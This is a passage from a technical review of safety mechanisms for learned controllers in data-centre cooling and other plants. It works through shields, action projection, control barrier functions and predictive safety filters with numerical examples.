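Google's later publications do not make clear whether operators widened the boundaries. In its environmental report, Google (2019) repeated much of the 2018 text, including the 30% figure and the description of the boundaries as purposefully constrained, but left out the sentence about expanding them, perhaps only for length. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a current web page about its data centres, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, compared with 1.11 in 2018. The page does not mention AI control of cooling, and newer buildings could explain the drop as easily as better control. Latitude Media's *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve* lists AI models that fine-tune cooling among the efficiency measures in which Google leads, so some form of the work seems to have continued.

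Luo and colleagues built on the approach in two commercial buildings outside Google's own sites. Gao later built Phaidra, a company that uses reinforcement learning to control customers' industrial facilities directly, as he explains in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*.

### A controller that learned in three hours

Another group at Google tried a simpler kind of direct control and published far more detail about it. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, also 2018) describes a learned controller for the server floor, where dozens of air handlers cool the air with chilled water and blow it into the aisles between the servers. Previously, a separate conventional PID loop controlled each air handler's fan and water valve. The loops worked independently, so some units could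 end up at full capacity while others did little. The learned controller replaced these loops and controlled all the fans and valves.

It started with almost no knowledge of the plant and explored for three hours by changing each command at random:

u(t+1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)), with v drawn at random between −Δ and Δ

If a fan may run between 40% and 80% and is now at 78%, a random step of +4 percentage points would take it to 82%, so the formula sets it to 80%. For a single command, this clipping is the same as projection. Lazic and colleagues chose the range from historical data, and for a plant without such data they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. They limited the step size Δ because large changes can wear out the hardware.

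These limits apply to each command separately. Past data may show that every fan has run safely at 40%, but not that all the fans in one area can run at 40% together when the servers are busy. In the reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) published by NIPS, a machine learning conference, one reviewer asked whether safety during exploration depended only on the step limit, or whether anyone was also monitoring temperatures at critical points. The paper describes the limits on range and step size, but no rule for stopping exploration if the servers get too warm.

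From the exploration data, the software fitted a linear model:

x(t) = Σ Aₖ·x(t−k) + Σ Bₖ·u(t−k) + C·d(t−1), with both sums over k = 1 to 5

Here x is the temperatures and air pressures, u is the fan and valve commands, and d is the disturbances (server power and the temperature of the incoming water). Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the last two and a half minutes of data. Three hours of data contain only 360 steps. That was enough because Lazic and colleagues assumed that each reading depends only on nearby equipment, and because the regular layout of the floor let them use the same coefficients in many places.

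Every 30 seconds the controller plans a sequence of commands and executes only the first. It looks for the sequence that keeps temperatures and pressures close to their setpoints with the least use of fans and water. The software builds the range and step limits into the calculation, so no command can break them. It only penalizes deviations in temperature and pressure, much as a reward function would, so the design does not guarantee that these stay within their limits.

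Lazic and colleagues ran the controller for one day with the same temperature targets as the PID loops and compared the results with a week of PID control. The comparison below uses the controller's own measure of cost and includes only periods when conditions were close to the targets.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID loops | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
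| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller did best at high load and cost more than the PID loops when the water was cool and the load low. Overall, it was 18% lower on the cost measure it was built to minimise and saved 6% in dollars. A version that directly controlled the air temperature at the servers saved about 9%. Lazic and colleagues attribute this partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, which are closer to the limits.

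They also trained a model on a week of data from the PID loops, 56 times as much as the three hours of exploration provided. The controller that used this model cost more to run (117.9 against 110.2) and missed its targets by more. The PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could learn that pattern instead of the effect of the fans and valves. This weakens the case for attributing the improvement in Gamble and Gao's graph to the number of training examples alone, since what the data covered may have mattered more than the amount.

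Each test of the learned controller lasted about a day, and Lazic and colleagues say that measuring the savings precisely would take longer experiments. They add that the controller might have to explore again in long-term use, as equipment drifts or rare conditions occur, but they did not test this.

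## Shields and action projection for reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2022

Google's operators wrote the limits for their learned controllers by hand. From 2017, researchers published methods that calculate the set of safe actions from a model of the plant. Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, and suit plants with a few on/off or stepped commands. Projection comes from optimisation and suits continuous commands such as a temperature or an airflow. Later work has extended both methods. The evidence for the early versions is almost entirely proofs and simulations.

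### A shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, whether the valve is open or not. A learned controller opens and closes the valve to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in an unknown way. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

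The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step":

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions, which tracks how recently the valve moved.

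The designer then supplies an abstract model of the plant. In this model, the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre a second when the valve is closed. The model does not include probabilities or energy.

Combining the rules with the model produces a game between two players. The controller chooses the valve position, and an opponent chooses how the level changes within the ranges the model allows. The controller loses if it breaks a rule. The opponent represents everything the controller cannot influence and always plays to win, so an unlikely rise in level counts as much as a likely one. The tank's game has 602 states, which matches 100 levels times six valve conditions, plus two states that mark the end.

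An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the losing states. If the valve has to stay open for one more second and the level is 98 or 99 litres, the tank might overflow, so these states are lost. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 and 97 litres are lost too, because a second later the level could be 98 or 99. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with two seconds still to go, so the controller must not open it there. The state at 94 litres is not lost, because the controller can leave the valve closed.

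The algorithm stops when it finds no more lost states. The remaining states form the winning region, which is an invariant set whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in this region. For the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

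### Masking, replacement and the limits of the proof

A shield can use masking or replacement. With masking, the controller chooses among the safe actions, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Replacement also works with a controller that has finished training and has no information about the shield. In the basic version, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the controller instead output a ranked list of actions, so the shield can execute the first safe one.

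Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the plant never breaks the rules and that the shield blocks an action only if some plant that fits the model could break a rule as a result. Both proofs depend on the model. If wear lets the valve pass 2.5 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5 litres. If the level sensor reads 2 litres too low, the shield will allow the valve to open at a true level of 95 litres, and the level could then reach 101 litres.

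If the level does something the model rules out, such as rising 3 litres in a second, the game counts as won, because the proof only covers plants that fit the model. A shield built this way would allow every action from then on. On real equipment, such a reading shows that the model is wrong, so it should trigger an alarm or the fallback controller. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review co-written by two of the people who introduced the method, says designers need to define a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as a fixed action or the safest one available.

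All the experiments were simulations. Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. Controllers with and without the shield both found the best policy for the tank, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In another test, a car had to drive around a block. The car with a shield never hit a wall, while the car without one was still hitting walls at the end of the simulation.

### Why large plants are difficult

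Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, which multiplies with each added variable. Three sensors with ten levels each give 1,000 combinations, and nine give a billion. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues received 50 values, so even ten levels for each would give 10⁵⁰ combinations. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

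The main way to shrink the model is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, as the tank model leaves out the heater. This helps less in a chiller plant, where most temperatures, flows and loads affect whether the water stays cold enough. Another approach is to split the problem into parts, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does for controllers that see only part of the plant's state. The traditional method often fails beyond 10,000 states in this harder setting, and splitting raises the limit about a hundredfold.

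Real levels and temperatures are continuous, so the designer has to divide their range into cells. Coarse cells make a shield too cautious. Suppose the tank's levels are divided into cells 5 litres wide, and the valve opens at 85 litres. The true level can rise to at most 91 litres in three seconds, but the calculation uses only the cell, which covers 85 to 90 litres. After one second it has to include the next cell, and it has to assume that the level might be near the top of that cell too. After three seconds it has to include an overflow. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve from 85 litres upwards, although opening it at any level below 94 would be safe. With cells 50 litres wide, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Narrower cells solve this, but in a plant with six variables, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 64.

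*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reduces the problem by changing variables so that the grid cells line up better with the plant's motion. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that builds compact shields from such grids and allows a different cell width for each variable.

It can also be impossible to calculate exactly which cells the plant might reach, particularly in hybrid systems, where quantities change smoothly but equipment switches on and off. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) simulate the plant from several starting points in each cell and record where it goes. This can miss a dangerous transition between two starting points, so the resulting shield is not proven safe. In simulations, including two industrial examples, it gave what the researchers call strong statistical safety guarantees.

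### Shields that accept some risk

If the opponent in the game might make a sensor or pump fail at any moment, there may be no action that is safe in every case. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a probabilistic model instead. As the 2025 review formulates it, the shield allows an action if the chance of a violation within h steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards.

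Because the shield checks each decision separately, the risks can add up. Suppose ε is 0.1% and the controller takes an action with exactly that risk every five minutes. After a day, or 288 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25%. To limit the risk per year, a designer has to account for how often the controller will take such actions. Later work on shielding includes *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), which addresses probabilistic guarantees, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

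### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

When commands are continuous, a safety layer can't list the safe actions one by one. Projection instead solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖a − p‖² over a, subject to cᵢ(s, a) ≤ Cᵢ for every limit i

Here p is the proposed action, a is the executed action and s is the state of the plant. The function cᵢ predicts a reading such as a temperature, and Cᵢ is its limit. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, so the squared term is the sum of the squared changes to the commands.

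Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a version simple enough for three lines of code. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and data centre cooling was one of their motivating examples. They assume that each reading changes in proportion to the action over one step:

next reading ≈ c + g·a

where c is the current reading and g lists how strongly each command affects it. A small neural network calculates g from the state of the plant.

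With a single limit C, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives the answer directly. It adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

½‖a − p‖² + λ·(c + g·a − C)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = p − λg. The correction therefore changes each command in proportion to its effect on the reading. If the proposal would break the limit, the nearest safe action lies exactly on it, so c + g·(p − λg) = C. Solving for λ gives

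λ = (c + g·p − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the proposal is safe and the safety layer sets λ to zero. With several limits, Dalal and colleagues calculate λ for each one and apply only the correction with the largest λ. This is correct if at most one limit is active at the solution, meaning that at most one limit affects where the nearest safe action lies.

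They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target without leaving a line or a cube, and in the other two a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, they first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions to train the network that calculates g. With the correction, the controller broke no limits in any of ten training runs on any task. They also tried replacing the correction with penalties in the reward that began at six different distances from the walls. All left many violations, and for the spaceship they made learning worse.

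Part of this success comes from safety margins. The ball's true range was 0 to 1, but the correction kept it between 0.1 and 0.9. Dalal and colleagues needed these margins because the method looks only one step ahead, and a moving spaceship can't stop at once. In a plant with long delays, like the chiller that takes four minutes to begin cooling, the margin would have to be wide enough to cover any change during the whole delay. The count of zero violations also excludes the recording stage, when an episode ended if the random actions broke a limit.

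Repeating one random action throughout an episode produced training data on which the network predicted more accurately, but the resulting correction worked less well than one trained with a new random action at each step. On Google's server floor, too, a small amount of varied data had been more useful than a large amount of uniform data.

### A data hall with a curved limit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (2022), give a case in which linear correction is not accurate enough. Their learned controller sets the temperature and the flow of the air supplied to a data hall. Once conditions settle, the temperature in the hot part of the hall is

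zone temperature = supply temperature + K/airflow

where K is proportional to the heat from the servers. The limit is 32°C, the maximum for a common class of servers.

For example, in a hall with K = 60 (about 60 kW of heat if the airflow is in kilograms per second), the learned controller proposes a supply temperature of 24°C and an airflow of 6. The zone would reach 24 + 60/6 = 34°C, which is 2°C too warm.

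The linear correction uses the slope of the formula at the proposed action. Raising the supply temperature by 1°C raises the zone temperature by 1°C, and raising the airflow by one unit changes it by −60/6², or −1.667°C. So g = (1, −1.667) and g·g = 3.778, which gives λ = 2/3.778 = 0.529. The corrected supply temperature is 24 − 0.529 = 23.47°C, and the corrected airflow is 6 + 0.529 × 1.667 = 6.88. The linear model predicts a zone temperature of exactly 32°C, while the full formula gives 23.47 + 60/6.88, or about 32.2°C.

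The error comes entirely from the airflow. Lowering the supply temperature by 0.53°C cools the zone by 0.53°C, as predicted. The linear model expects the extra airflow to remove another 1.47°C, but it removes only 1.28°C, because each additional unit of air cools less than the one before. If the airflow changes from f to f + Δ, the linear model underestimates the zone temperature by

K·Δ² / (f²·(f + Δ))

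This is never negative, so with this formula a linear correction that changes the airflow always leaves the zone too warm. A correction that left the airflow at 6 and lowered the supply temperature to 22°C would have given exactly 32°C.

Setting the limit 0.2°C lower is not quite enough, because the larger correction also has a larger error and the zone still reaches 32.03°C. A margin of 0.24°C is enough for airflow increases of up to 1 from a starting value of 6, since the formula gives an error of at most 60/(36 × 7), or 0.24°C.

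The nearest action also depends on the units. In kilograms per second, a change of 1 in airflow counts as much as a change of 1°C. If an engineer enters the airflow in tonnes per hour, the same physical change counts as 3.6, and the correction relies more on colder air:

| Action | Supply temperature | Airflow (kg/s) | Zone temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 24.00°C | 6.00 | 34.00°C |
| Linear correction, airflow in kg/s | 23.47°C | 6.88 | 32.19°C |
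| Exact nearest, airflow in kg/s | 23.29°C | 6.89 | 32.00°C |
| Linear correction, airflow in t/h | 22.35°C | 6.21 | 32.01°C |
| Exact nearest, airflow in t/h | 22.33°C | 6.20 | 32.00°C |

Both exact corrections are safe, but they use different amounts of energy. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow, so increasing airflow from 6 to 6.89 raises fan power by about half, while increasing it to 6.20 raises fan power by about a tenth. But supplying colder air makes the chiller use more energy. The projection doesn't account for energy use unless the designer chooses the scaling with energy in mind.

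A second limit causes another problem for the simple formula. Suppose the fans can deliver an airflow of at most 6.5. If software applies the linear correction and then reduces the airflow to 6.5, the zone reaches 32.7°C. The safety layer has to consider both limits together, which here means lowering the supply temperature to 22.77°C. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) also warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that several constraints may be active at once in complex systems.

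### Fitting a physical model to safe data

Predicting what happens above 32°C normally requires data from above 32°C, which no operator wants to collect. Wang and colleagues avoid this by starting from the conservation of energy:

dT/dt = f·(S − T)/(ρV) + Q/(αV)

T is the zone temperature, S the supply temperature, f the airflow, V the volume of the hall, ρ the density of air and Q the heat from the servers. When T stops changing, the equation becomes the formula above, with K = ρQ/α. The only number to fit is α, which depends on how much heat the air can hold. Records from a conventional controller that kept the hall cool are enough to fit it, because the same equation applies when the hall is too hot.

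They compared the physical model with a neural network that predicts the temperature from the last 20 control periods. When trained only on the safe records, the network predicted badly in unsafe conditions. Its average error fell below 0.5°C only when the training data included random exploration. The physical model's average error was below 0.9°C with safe data alone.

The learned controller first trained on the conventional controller's records to imitate it. It then trained for 50 simulated days, choosing an action every 15 minutes, while a safety layer replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. One version of the layer predicted the temperature at which the system would settle. Another used the full equation to follow the temperature through the 15 minutes, and searched a grid of possible actions for the nearest safe one, which took at most 0.2 seconds.

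The table below compares these with three other methods. The first results column gives counts for a hall cooled by chilled water, calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report. The other columns give the 75th percentile of violation size, including in a second hall whose cooling units use refrigerant directly.

| Method | Violations in 50 days, chilled water | Size of violations, chilled water | Size of violations, refrigerant |
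|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | about 500 | 14.5°C | 9.1°C |
| Simplex switching | about 360 | 7.6°C | 8.0°C |
| Linear projection | about 500 | 2.3°C | 2.7°C |
| Projection, settled temperature | about 450 | 1.5°C | 2.4°C |
| Projection, full equation | 5 | 0.8°C | 1.0°C |

Compared with the penalty, the full equation reduced violations by 99% in the chilled-water hall and by 94.5% in the other. Linear projection made violations much smaller but no less frequent, because it moves an unsafe action exactly onto the limit, where even a small error in the wrong direction produces a violation. The settled-temperature version gets the timing wrong, although its curve is right, because the cooling equipment can take longer than 15 minutes to carry out a new setpoint.

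The counts make projection look better against Simplex than it should. The original Simplex design switches to the fallback before a violation occurs, but in this test the fallback took over only after the hall was too hot, so every switch required a violation.

Wang and colleagues also ran the hall with a recorded server load that changed within each control period. They added a version designed for the load to rise as fast as it ever had in earlier records. This version had 18 violations, compared with 42 for the version without this assumption and 3,446 for the reward penalty. It used 82.2 kW on average, compared with 79.5 kW for the penalty and 110.7 kW for conventional control. It therefore avoided nearly all of the penalty's violations while keeping more than nine-tenths of the penalty's power saving over conventional control.

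In the simulations, the data centre used 22.7% to 26.6% less total power with the full-equation versions than with conventional control. These figures depend heavily on the simulator. In earlier tests without the safety layer, the learned controller reduced the servers' consumption by more than 20%, because it supplied colder air and the simulated server fans slowed down. A real data centre whose servers respond less to colder air would save less. The savings are not comparable with Google's 30%, which was for cooling energy alone.

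The model assumes a single temperature for the whole hall, so it can't detect a hot spot at one rack. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) finds that most studies of learned cooling still treat the data centre as a single zone or work at building level. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) continues the approach of Wang and colleagues, using thermodynamic models to correct the controller's exploration.

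### Projection inside the policy

In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021), Chen, Donti and colleagues made the projection the last layer of the policy's neural network. Because the layer is differentiable, training can calculate how a change in the proposed action would alter the executed one, and so take the correction into account.

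Their first test was a simulated heating system for a 600 m² space in Pittsburgh. The controller chose the temperature of the heating water every 15 minutes, and the space had to stay between 21.9°C and 25.5°C while people were there. The projection used a linear model of the building to correct a three-hour plan of 12 actions instead of a single action. Each future temperature depends on all the earlier actions, so a limit on the temperature at 8 a.m. also restricts the heating at 6 a.m. The controller carried out the first action, then planned again.

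From the first day, the projection's look-ahead made the new controller heat the room before people arrived, although its training data contained no examples of this. The data came from a conventional controller that turned on the heat when people arrived, so the room was too cold in the mornings.

On some cold mornings the room was still too cold, because even three hours of full heating were not enough. By then there was no safe plan to project onto. Chen and colleagues note that a longer plan could in principle prevent this. Their controller used 4% less heating energy than the best earlier learned controller, but this difference is smaller than the variation between their five training runs. They also cite one of their earlier experiments, in which projection with a linear model kept a real house within its temperature range.

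The second test used a simulated electricity grid with 21 solar installations connected through inverters. Too much solar power can push the voltage above its limit of 105% of the normal value. The controller acted every second for a week and broke no voltage limit in 604,800 steps, even though its neural network started with random weights. The voltage exceeded the limit 22% of the time under a standard rule based on local voltage.

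Here too, the projection used a linear model of a nonlinear system. But the model's largest possible error was known, and Chen and colleagues tightened the limits by that amount, as the 0.24°C margin does in the data hall. This left some solar power unused. After a day of learning, the controller did almost as well as the best possible controller with the same linear model, but not as well as one with the exact equations. The exact calculation took 1.02 seconds on a laptop, too long for a controller that acts every second, while the projection took 8.6 milliseconds.

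For most plants, nobody knows such an error bound in advance. Su and colleagues say shields and projection can enforce hard constraints, but warn that either may allow brief violations in real use if the model is inaccurate. A successor method by Kochdumper and colleagues bases the projection on reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a plant could reach instead of a single prediction.

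## Barrier functions and predictive safety filters, 2014 to 2026

Projection that looks only one step ahead lets the plant approach its limit at full speed until it may be too late to stop. A control barrier function prevents this by slowing the plant as it nears the limit. A predictive safety filter also prevents this, by accepting an action only if it can find a plan that keeps the plant safe afterwards. Both ideas come from control theory, and most of the early examples are robots and cars.

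### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function h(x) measures how much safety margin the plant has in state x. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a tank whose level must not exceed 80%, h = 80 − level.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a region exactly when h is not falling at any point on the edge. That leaves open what the controller may do further inside. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere, so a tank at 50% could never be filled any further. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, the journal version of work from 2014, used a much looser condition:

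dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = γ·h. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it is zero. With the linear choice, a margin that shrinks as fast as allowed follows h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

Controllers that act in steps need a discrete version. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, work from the engineering company Bosch, use

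h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now), with s between 0 and 1

With s = 0.2, each step must keep at least 80% of the margin. The table shows what happens in the tank when a learned controller proposes a rise of 3 points.

| Level | Margin h | Largest rise allowed | Executed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 65% | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 79% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With s = 1, the rule only requires the next level to be at or below 80%, so the filter would allow the full 3-point rise from 75%. With s = 0.05, it would allow a rise of only 0.25 points from the same level. Wabersich and colleagues recommend small values of s for plants with slow actuators, noisy measurements or strict safety buffers.

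The filter can block safe actions. If the valve can shut at once, a rise from 75% to 78% does no harm, but s = 0.2 forbids it. In *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out that any controller that keeps a bounded region invariant satisfies the condition for some α. But the designer has to choose one α in advance, and that choice will usually exclude some safe behaviour.

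### The smallest change to the proposed action

To turn the condition into a safety layer, software looks for the action a closest to the proposed action p:

minimise ½‖a − p‖² over a, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·a) ≥ −α(h(x))

The plant model is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·a, so the left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The optimisation problem is the projection from the previous section with a different constraint. It is a quadratic programme, meaning that it has a squared objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

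In 2016, Ames and colleagues used a quadratic programme to combine safety with performance. Their simulated cruise control treated the driver's chosen speed as a goal it could relax and a safe distance from the car ahead as a strict constraint, so it slowed down behind a slower car to keep that distance. A plant could treat a temperature setpoint and a pressure limit in the same way.

The programme only needs a proposed action, so it also works with a learned controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, credit Cheng and colleagues with combining reinforcement learning with this kind of filter and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the plant's behaviour from data. Emam and colleagues then extended the approach to plants with disturbances.

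The term "barrier function" can also mean a change to the training objective rather than a safety layer. Su and colleagues use it this way when they list barrier functions among methods that encourage a learned controller to respect limits but cannot guarantee that it will.

### Valves that cannot close fast enough

The guarantee requires that, in every state inside the region, some available action satisfies the condition. Actuator limits can make this impossible. Suppose the tank's inflow is at most 5 points per step, the valve can change it by only 1 point each step, and nothing flows out. At a level of 75% and a flow of 4, the rule with s = 0.2 allows a rise of 1, but the valve can only reduce the flow to 3, so the quadratic programme has no solution. Even if the valve closes as fast as it can, the level rises to 78%, 80% and then 81%.

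So h = 80 − level is not a valid barrier function for every state of this tank. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating in advance where the programme has a solution and identifying conflicts that no choice of tuning values can remove. The method covers plants with linear models, and the paper illustrates it with an aircraft.

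A common remedy is to build h from a backup manoeuvre. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest margin the plant would reach if the backup took over in state x. In the tank the backup is to close the valve at full speed. For a whole-number flow q, this gives

h = 80 − level − q·(q − 1)/2

At 75% with a flow of 4, h is 80 − 75 − 6 = −1, so the state is already unsafe. At 70% with the same flow, h is 4. A backup that closes the valve more slowly gives a smaller safe region. Most plants have no such formula, so software has to simulate the manoeuvre and work out how the result changes with each variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

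The slow valve causes a second difficulty. The command changes the flow, and only the flow changes the level, so the action does not appear in dh/dt at all. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual solution, a higher-order barrier function. For the tank, the designer defines a second margin

ψ = γ₁·h − q

and requires dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂·ψ. The command does affect ψ, because it changes q. Keeping ψ at or above zero means that the flow never exceeds γ₁·h. With γ₁ = 0.2 per minute, the flow may be at most 4 points a minute at 60% and 1 point a minute at 75%. The guarantee covers only states that meet both conditions at the start, so a tank at 75% with a flow of 4 is outside it.

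In 2016, Ames and colleagues called it an open question how to design barrier functions when the actuators also have limits. Garg and colleagues have since shown how to construct barrier functions that account for both actuator limits and disturbances.

### Delays, model errors and faulty sensors

A delay can break the guarantee even if the valve is fast. Suppose each command takes effect two steps late, the tank starts at 50%, and the learned controller always asks for the largest rise the rule allows. The filter at first approves rises of 6 points, and whenever it checks the level, two more approved rises have yet to take effect. The level passes 80% and peaks at 81.2%.

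The filter can avoid this by adding up the pending commands and applying the rule to the level they will produce. At 70% with two rises of 3 points pending, it should use 76% and allow a rise of 0.8 points instead of 2. It also needs an extra margin for prediction errors. If an unmeasured inflow can add half a point per step, the level could be 1.5 points higher than predicted by the end of the step in which the new command acts, so the designer would have to lower the limit to 78.5%.

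The time between commands also matters. The continuous condition with γ = 0.2 per minute allows the level to rise by 1 point a minute at 75%. If the controller holds that flow, the level reaches 80% after five minutes and 85% after ten. Garg and colleagues count this among the practical problems of implementing barrier functions. The discrete rule avoids this problem by checking the predicted level at the end of the step.

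Barrier functions tolerate some model error. If the tank is at 82%, h is −2, and the rule with s = 0.2 requires h to be at least −1.6 at the next step, so the level must fall to 81.6% or lower. The violation shrinks by at least a fifth at each step, as long as some available action can lower the level enough. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues see this return to the safe region as a practical advantage, because noise and model errors can push a real system out of it.

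But a persistent error can still keep the level above the limit. If it rises by half a point more than predicted at every step, the plant settles where the required fall just cancels the error:

h = 0.8·h − 0.5, so h = −2.5 and the level is 82.5%

To prevent this, the filter can subtract half a point from every rise it allows. At 75% the learned controller could then raise the level by 0.5 points instead of 1, and above 77.5% could not raise it at all.

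In both cases the distance from the limit is the error divided by s. It would be 10 points with s = 0.05 and half a point with s = 1. A small s makes the filter intervene earlier but correct a persistent error more slowly, so the plant needs a much larger margin.

A faulty sensor gives the filter the wrong value of h. If the level sensor reads up to 3 points too low, the designer can lower the limit by 3 points. No margin is enough if the sensor sticks at 50%, because the filter would then allow a rise of 6 points at every step, and the tank would overflow on the ninth. An independent high-level switch that closes the inlet would prevent the overflow, unless someone has bypassed it.

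### Planning a way back before acting

The quadratic programme finds the smallest correction for the current step, even if a slightly larger one now would avoid a much larger one later. The predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced it for reinforcement learning on plants with nonlinear models. At each step it solves

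minimise ‖p − u₀‖ over a plan u₀, u₁, …, u(N−1)

subject to these conditions:

- The model predicts each state from the one before, starting from the current state.
- Every planned action and every predicted state is within its limits.
- The last state is in a terminal safe set.

The filter executes only u₀, the first action of its plan. The remaining actions are a backup that the plant follows only if the filter later fails to find a new safe plan. If the learned controller's proposed action can begin a safe plan, the filter passes it unchanged.

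The terminal safe set is a set of states from which a known controller can keep the plant safe forever. For the tank, it can be all states with the valve closed and the level at or below 80%, and the known controller keeps the valve closed. If plans did not have to end in this set, a three-step plan could end at 79% with the valve wide open.

In this example, the tank with the slow valve starts at 50% with the full flow of 5, and the learned controller always proposes full flow. The table shows the level under each of three filters.

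| Step | Next level must be at most 80% | Barrier rule, s = 0.2 | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | 70% | 67.2% | 70% |
| 5 | 75% | 69.8% | 74% |
| 6 | 80% | 71.8% | 77% |
| 7 | 84% | 73.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 87% | 74.8% | 80% |

The check on the next level detects the problem only at 80%, when the valve needs five more steps to close. The predictive filter allows full flow at 65% because it can complete the plan 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which brings the level to exactly 80%. At 70% it has to start closing the valve. The barrier rule also keeps the tank safe but fills it much more slowly. It works here because s is small enough that the valve can close as fast as the rule requires. With s = 0.5 the rule would allow full flow at 70% and then require a flow of 2.5 at 75%, when the valve could only reduce the flow to 4.

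If the filter has a safe plan at one step, it also has one at the next. After it executes the first action of the plan above, the remaining actions (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) are still safe from the new state, and the valve can stay closed after that. Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover the case where the filter cannot find a new plan of full length. The filter then looks for a plan one step shorter, which must exist because the rest of the old plan qualifies. It can repeat this until the plant reaches the terminal safe set, where the known controller takes over.

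With a terminal safe set, a plan with too few steps makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. To allow full flow in the tank, the filter needs a six-step plan, with one step for the proposed action and five to close the valve. With only three steps, it would reject any flow above 2 because the valve could not close in time.

This argument assumes that the plant behaves as the model predicts. If each step with an open valve can bring in half a percentage point more than planned, the level can end up 2.5 points too high. The filter would then have to plan to stop at 77.5%, and could allow full flow only up to 62.5%.

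Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more for later steps of the plan, because errors accumulate. At planned step i, they reduce each limit by the fraction

ε·(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r), with r = √ρ

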